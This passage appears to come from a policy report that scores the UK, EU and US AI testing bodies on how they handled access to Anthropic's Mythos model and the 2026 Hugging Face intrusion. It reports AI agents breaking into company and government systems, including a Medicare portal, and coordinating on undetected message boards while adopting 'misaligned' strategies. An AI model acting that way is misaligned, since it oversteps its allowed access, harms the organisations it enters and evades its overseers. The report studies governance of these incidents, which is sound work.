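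The AI Office had been in regular contact with Anthropic since August 2025, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, but these contacts did not give the office access to Mythos. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 May that the Commission had met the company four or five times but had not yet discussed access in concrete terms, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. Anthropic also declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It reportedly objected to the short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

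National agencies in Europe did little better. Politico contacted eight of them in April, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The BSI had been in touch with the company for some weeks before the announcement and said it had learned useful things about how Mythos worked, but it had not been able to test the model.

Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend the company told the Commission that it would let ENISA use Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, and the American export restrictions complicated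 their talks. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that on 1 July the Commission confirmed the offer had still not led to access.

On 10 September, 156 days after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, Regnier announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

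ENISA and the AI Office are separate bodies, and no public evidence shows that the AI Office has ever had access to Mythos. But in May OpenAI was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, with the office, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. In AISI's tests, the ordinary GPT-5.5 took over the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the early Mythos Preview. A well-staffed AI Office could therefore have measured roughly the same danger without Anthropic's help, but it has not published any such test.

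Regnier had said in the spring that the AI Office would use the powers it was due to gain in August to get Mythos "if needed". ENISA got access 39 days after those powers took effect. The threat may have helped, although Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the US had also eased its restrictions, which removed another obstacle. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, had argued in June that the EU was "queuing" for a view of a threat to its own infrastructure, and wanted the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking skills itself.

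ENISA's wait for Mythos mattered because other developers were catching up. By July the Chinese model Kimi K3 could occasionally take over the same mock network, and its developer planned to release the weights by 27 July, 111 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Defenders who learned of the danger in April could use those 111 days to repair their systems. ENISA received Mythos 45 days after the planned release date.

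| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they knew and from whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 7 April | US officials | Anthropic told them about Mythos Preview | Treasury and Federal Reserve briefed banks |
| By 10 April | AISI | Its own tests of an early version | Public report on 13 April, with security advice |
| May | AISI | Its own tests of a newer version | Updated results and trend estimates |
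| By 11 May | AI Office | Meetings with Anthropic, without access to Mythos | Continued requests for access |
| June, days before the restriction | CAISI | Apparently its own tests | Little visible influence on the export decision |
| By 10 September | ENISA | Access to Mythos 5 from Anthropic | Testing began |

### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure earlier that week and reached some internal datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

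European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed the day before that its models had broken into three companies during tests. The officials did not say when either company briefed the Commission. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so the Commission probably learned early only about OpenAI's role in it, perhaps just hours before everyone else.

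Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had been briefed on the OpenAI incident by 23 July. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reported the briefing but not whether it came before OpenAI's announcement. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. There is no public evidence that AISI, CAISI or any British official knew in advance.

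OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and its agents had been coordinating on undetected message boards for months. A formal request from the AI Office in June would therefore probably not have uncovered the problem. Finding it would have required examining OpenAI's own monitoring records, which none of the three bodies is known to have done.

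OpenAI said that a highly capable research model, which it used only internally, was mainly responsible for the attack. The American government is not known to have tested that model. Rosen and Covino had warned that CAISI's agreements seemed to cover only models intended for release. By coincidence, CAISI had just published a detailed assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack.

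Testing the research model beforehand might not have been enough. Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship, Sol, also took part in the intrusion. AISI had examined Sol's generation, GPT-5.6, and found flaws in its safeguards, but such a test does not show whether the company's own test environment is secure. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the incident was largely a failure of containment, since OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and did not isolate them properly. If they are right, inspecting test facilities would have been more useful than measuring hacking skill again.

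In July, OpenAI treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem. In September it concluded that the models had turned to "misaligned" strategies, meaning behaviour nobody had approved, to solve hard tasks, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Both explanations can be true, but the first calls for better isolation to contain the models and the second for different training to change their behaviour. A government that relied on the July account would have had an explanation that OpenAI later found incomplete.

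### What governments did about it

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Obernolte cited the intrusion at a House hearing to argue that CAISI's work was urgent, FedScoop reported. The Senate inquiry began in September, when members of a subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. CAISI later issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, but Congress had not increased the centre's budget by December.

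On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations, including some governments, about potentially harmful activity by its models. According to press reports cited by MeriTalk, the affected bodies included the US Commerce Department, which the testing centre is part of. There is no sign that the centre had detected the activity on the department's sites.

The intrusion happened three weeks before the EU's AI Office could impose fines. Soares reported that an association of small European technology companies described Europe's initial response as "silence". The office sent formal requests for information on 24 August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the case as the first real test of the new rules. By December the office had asked further questions but had not announced a compulsory test or a fine.

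The British response left the law unchanged, and AISI continued to work with developers by agreement.

OpenAI decided who could examine the evidence, and none of the outside reviewers it named was a government body. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the intrusion and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two private research organisations, on an assessment of the models' behaviour. These organisations have relevant expertise, and their findings helped the public.

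Woodward and Rogoyski cite a BBC report of 6 August that Meta had also said its AI had hacked another company. Meta had no announced testing agreement with CAISI or AISI and had not signed the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Act still applies to Meta's general-purpose models on the EU market, so the AI Office is the only one of the three bodies that can require the company to answer questions.

### The Australian Medicare portal

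Governments can be warned late even when an incident affects their own systems. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. The case appears in a list of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, kept by the website that published Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

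An Australian rule with the same 72-hour deadline as New York's RAISE Act would have required a warning by 3 September at the latest, if it covered this kind of access. A more skilled testing body would not have helped much, because testing whether a model can enter a portal does not show whether it has already done so.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they knew and from whom | What followed |
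|---|---|---|---|
| Before 21 July, date unknown | European Commission | OpenAI told it about the incident | Talks, then formal requests on 24 August |
| By 23 July | White House | Kratsios had received a briefing, source unknown | Monitoring |
| Before 30 July, date unknown | European Commission | Anthropic told it about three intrusions | Talks, then formal requests on 24 August |
| No date known | AISI and CAISI | No public evidence of early knowledge | Guidance from the American centre in the autumn |
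| 10 September | Australian government | OpenAI reported access it had learned of in August | Response unclear |
| By 25 September | Organisations affected, including governments | OpenAI sent notices about its models' activity | OpenAI continued its review |

### Scoring the three bodies

The scores below are based on what each body is publicly known to have done in these two cases, using the four tests of coverage, depth, speed and uptake. "None known" means there is no public evidence, so the true score could be higher.

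| Body | Case | Coverage | Depth | Speed | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mythos | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| AISI | Hugging Face | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| AI Office | Mythos | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| AI Office | Hugging Face | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| American centre | Mythos | Good | Unclear | Good | Poor |
| American centre | Hugging Face | None known | None known | None known | Poor |

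AISI did best on Mythos. It tested two versions, compared them with rival models and published within a week of the announcement. Its coverage was good until September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Uptake of its results was only fair, because the main evidence comes from a minister who did not explain what action AISI had taken. Still, the British government turned the results into public advice, and its intelligence agencies gained access to the model through AISI.

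The AI Office held meetings about Mythos for four months before its powers began, but is not known to have had access to it by the end of that period. It did better in the Hugging Face case because both developers told it about their incidents, and it could demand more when it found their documents insufficient. Its knowledge still lacks depth. It relied on the companies' accounts of what had happened, and in November the Commission said it still lacked an overall picture.

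The American centre's poor score for uptake on Mythos is the most striking in the table. It apparently had the model, the skills and a place in the department that made the decision, and it had finished testing in time, so better testers or faster access would have changed little. The AI Office, by contrast, could have acted from August on a dangerous finding about Mythos, but it had no test of its own to base one on.

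AISI has the higher overall score, but that depends heavily on the Mythos case. If a government mainly fears accidents inside companies, the AI Office's performance is more encouraging than AISI's, because a developer that doesn't want to say more about an accident can still expect a formal request for information from the AI Office.

### How much of this was design

Some of the difference comes from where the companies are based rather than how governments designed these bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so the US government could speak to them early and interrupt other countries' access. No change to the AI Office's mandate would have prevented the June export restrictions. If a company in Paris had developed Mythos, the AI Office would probably have had an easier time and CAISI a harder one.

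Timing also helped AISI, which had been testing models for more than two years when Mythos Preview appeared. The AI Office could not enforce its requests until four months later. Personal and political disputes mattered too, since the White House was at odds with Anthropic and had just dismissed CAISI's director. A different administration might have used CAISI's findings far more.

AISI probably looks better in the public record than it should, because it publishes more than the others. CAISI may have given officials excellent classified briefings on Mythos, and the AI Office may have learned a great deal from its confidential talks. Both cases became public because companies or victims disclosed them, so they are no evidence about incidents that everyone involved kept quiet. Both also concern cyberattacks, where an institute can build a mock network and count successful attempts. The ranking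 could be different for biological weapons, which are harder to test safely and depend more on secret knowledge.

Mythos 5.1 allows a somewhat fairer comparison of legal power with voluntary access, because Anthropic released it on 1 September, after the AI Office's powers had begun. Nine days later, AISI had not received it under its agreement, and the Commission said ENISA would not receive it either. But nine days is too short for a compulsory evaluation, and there is no sign that the AI Office had tried to start one.
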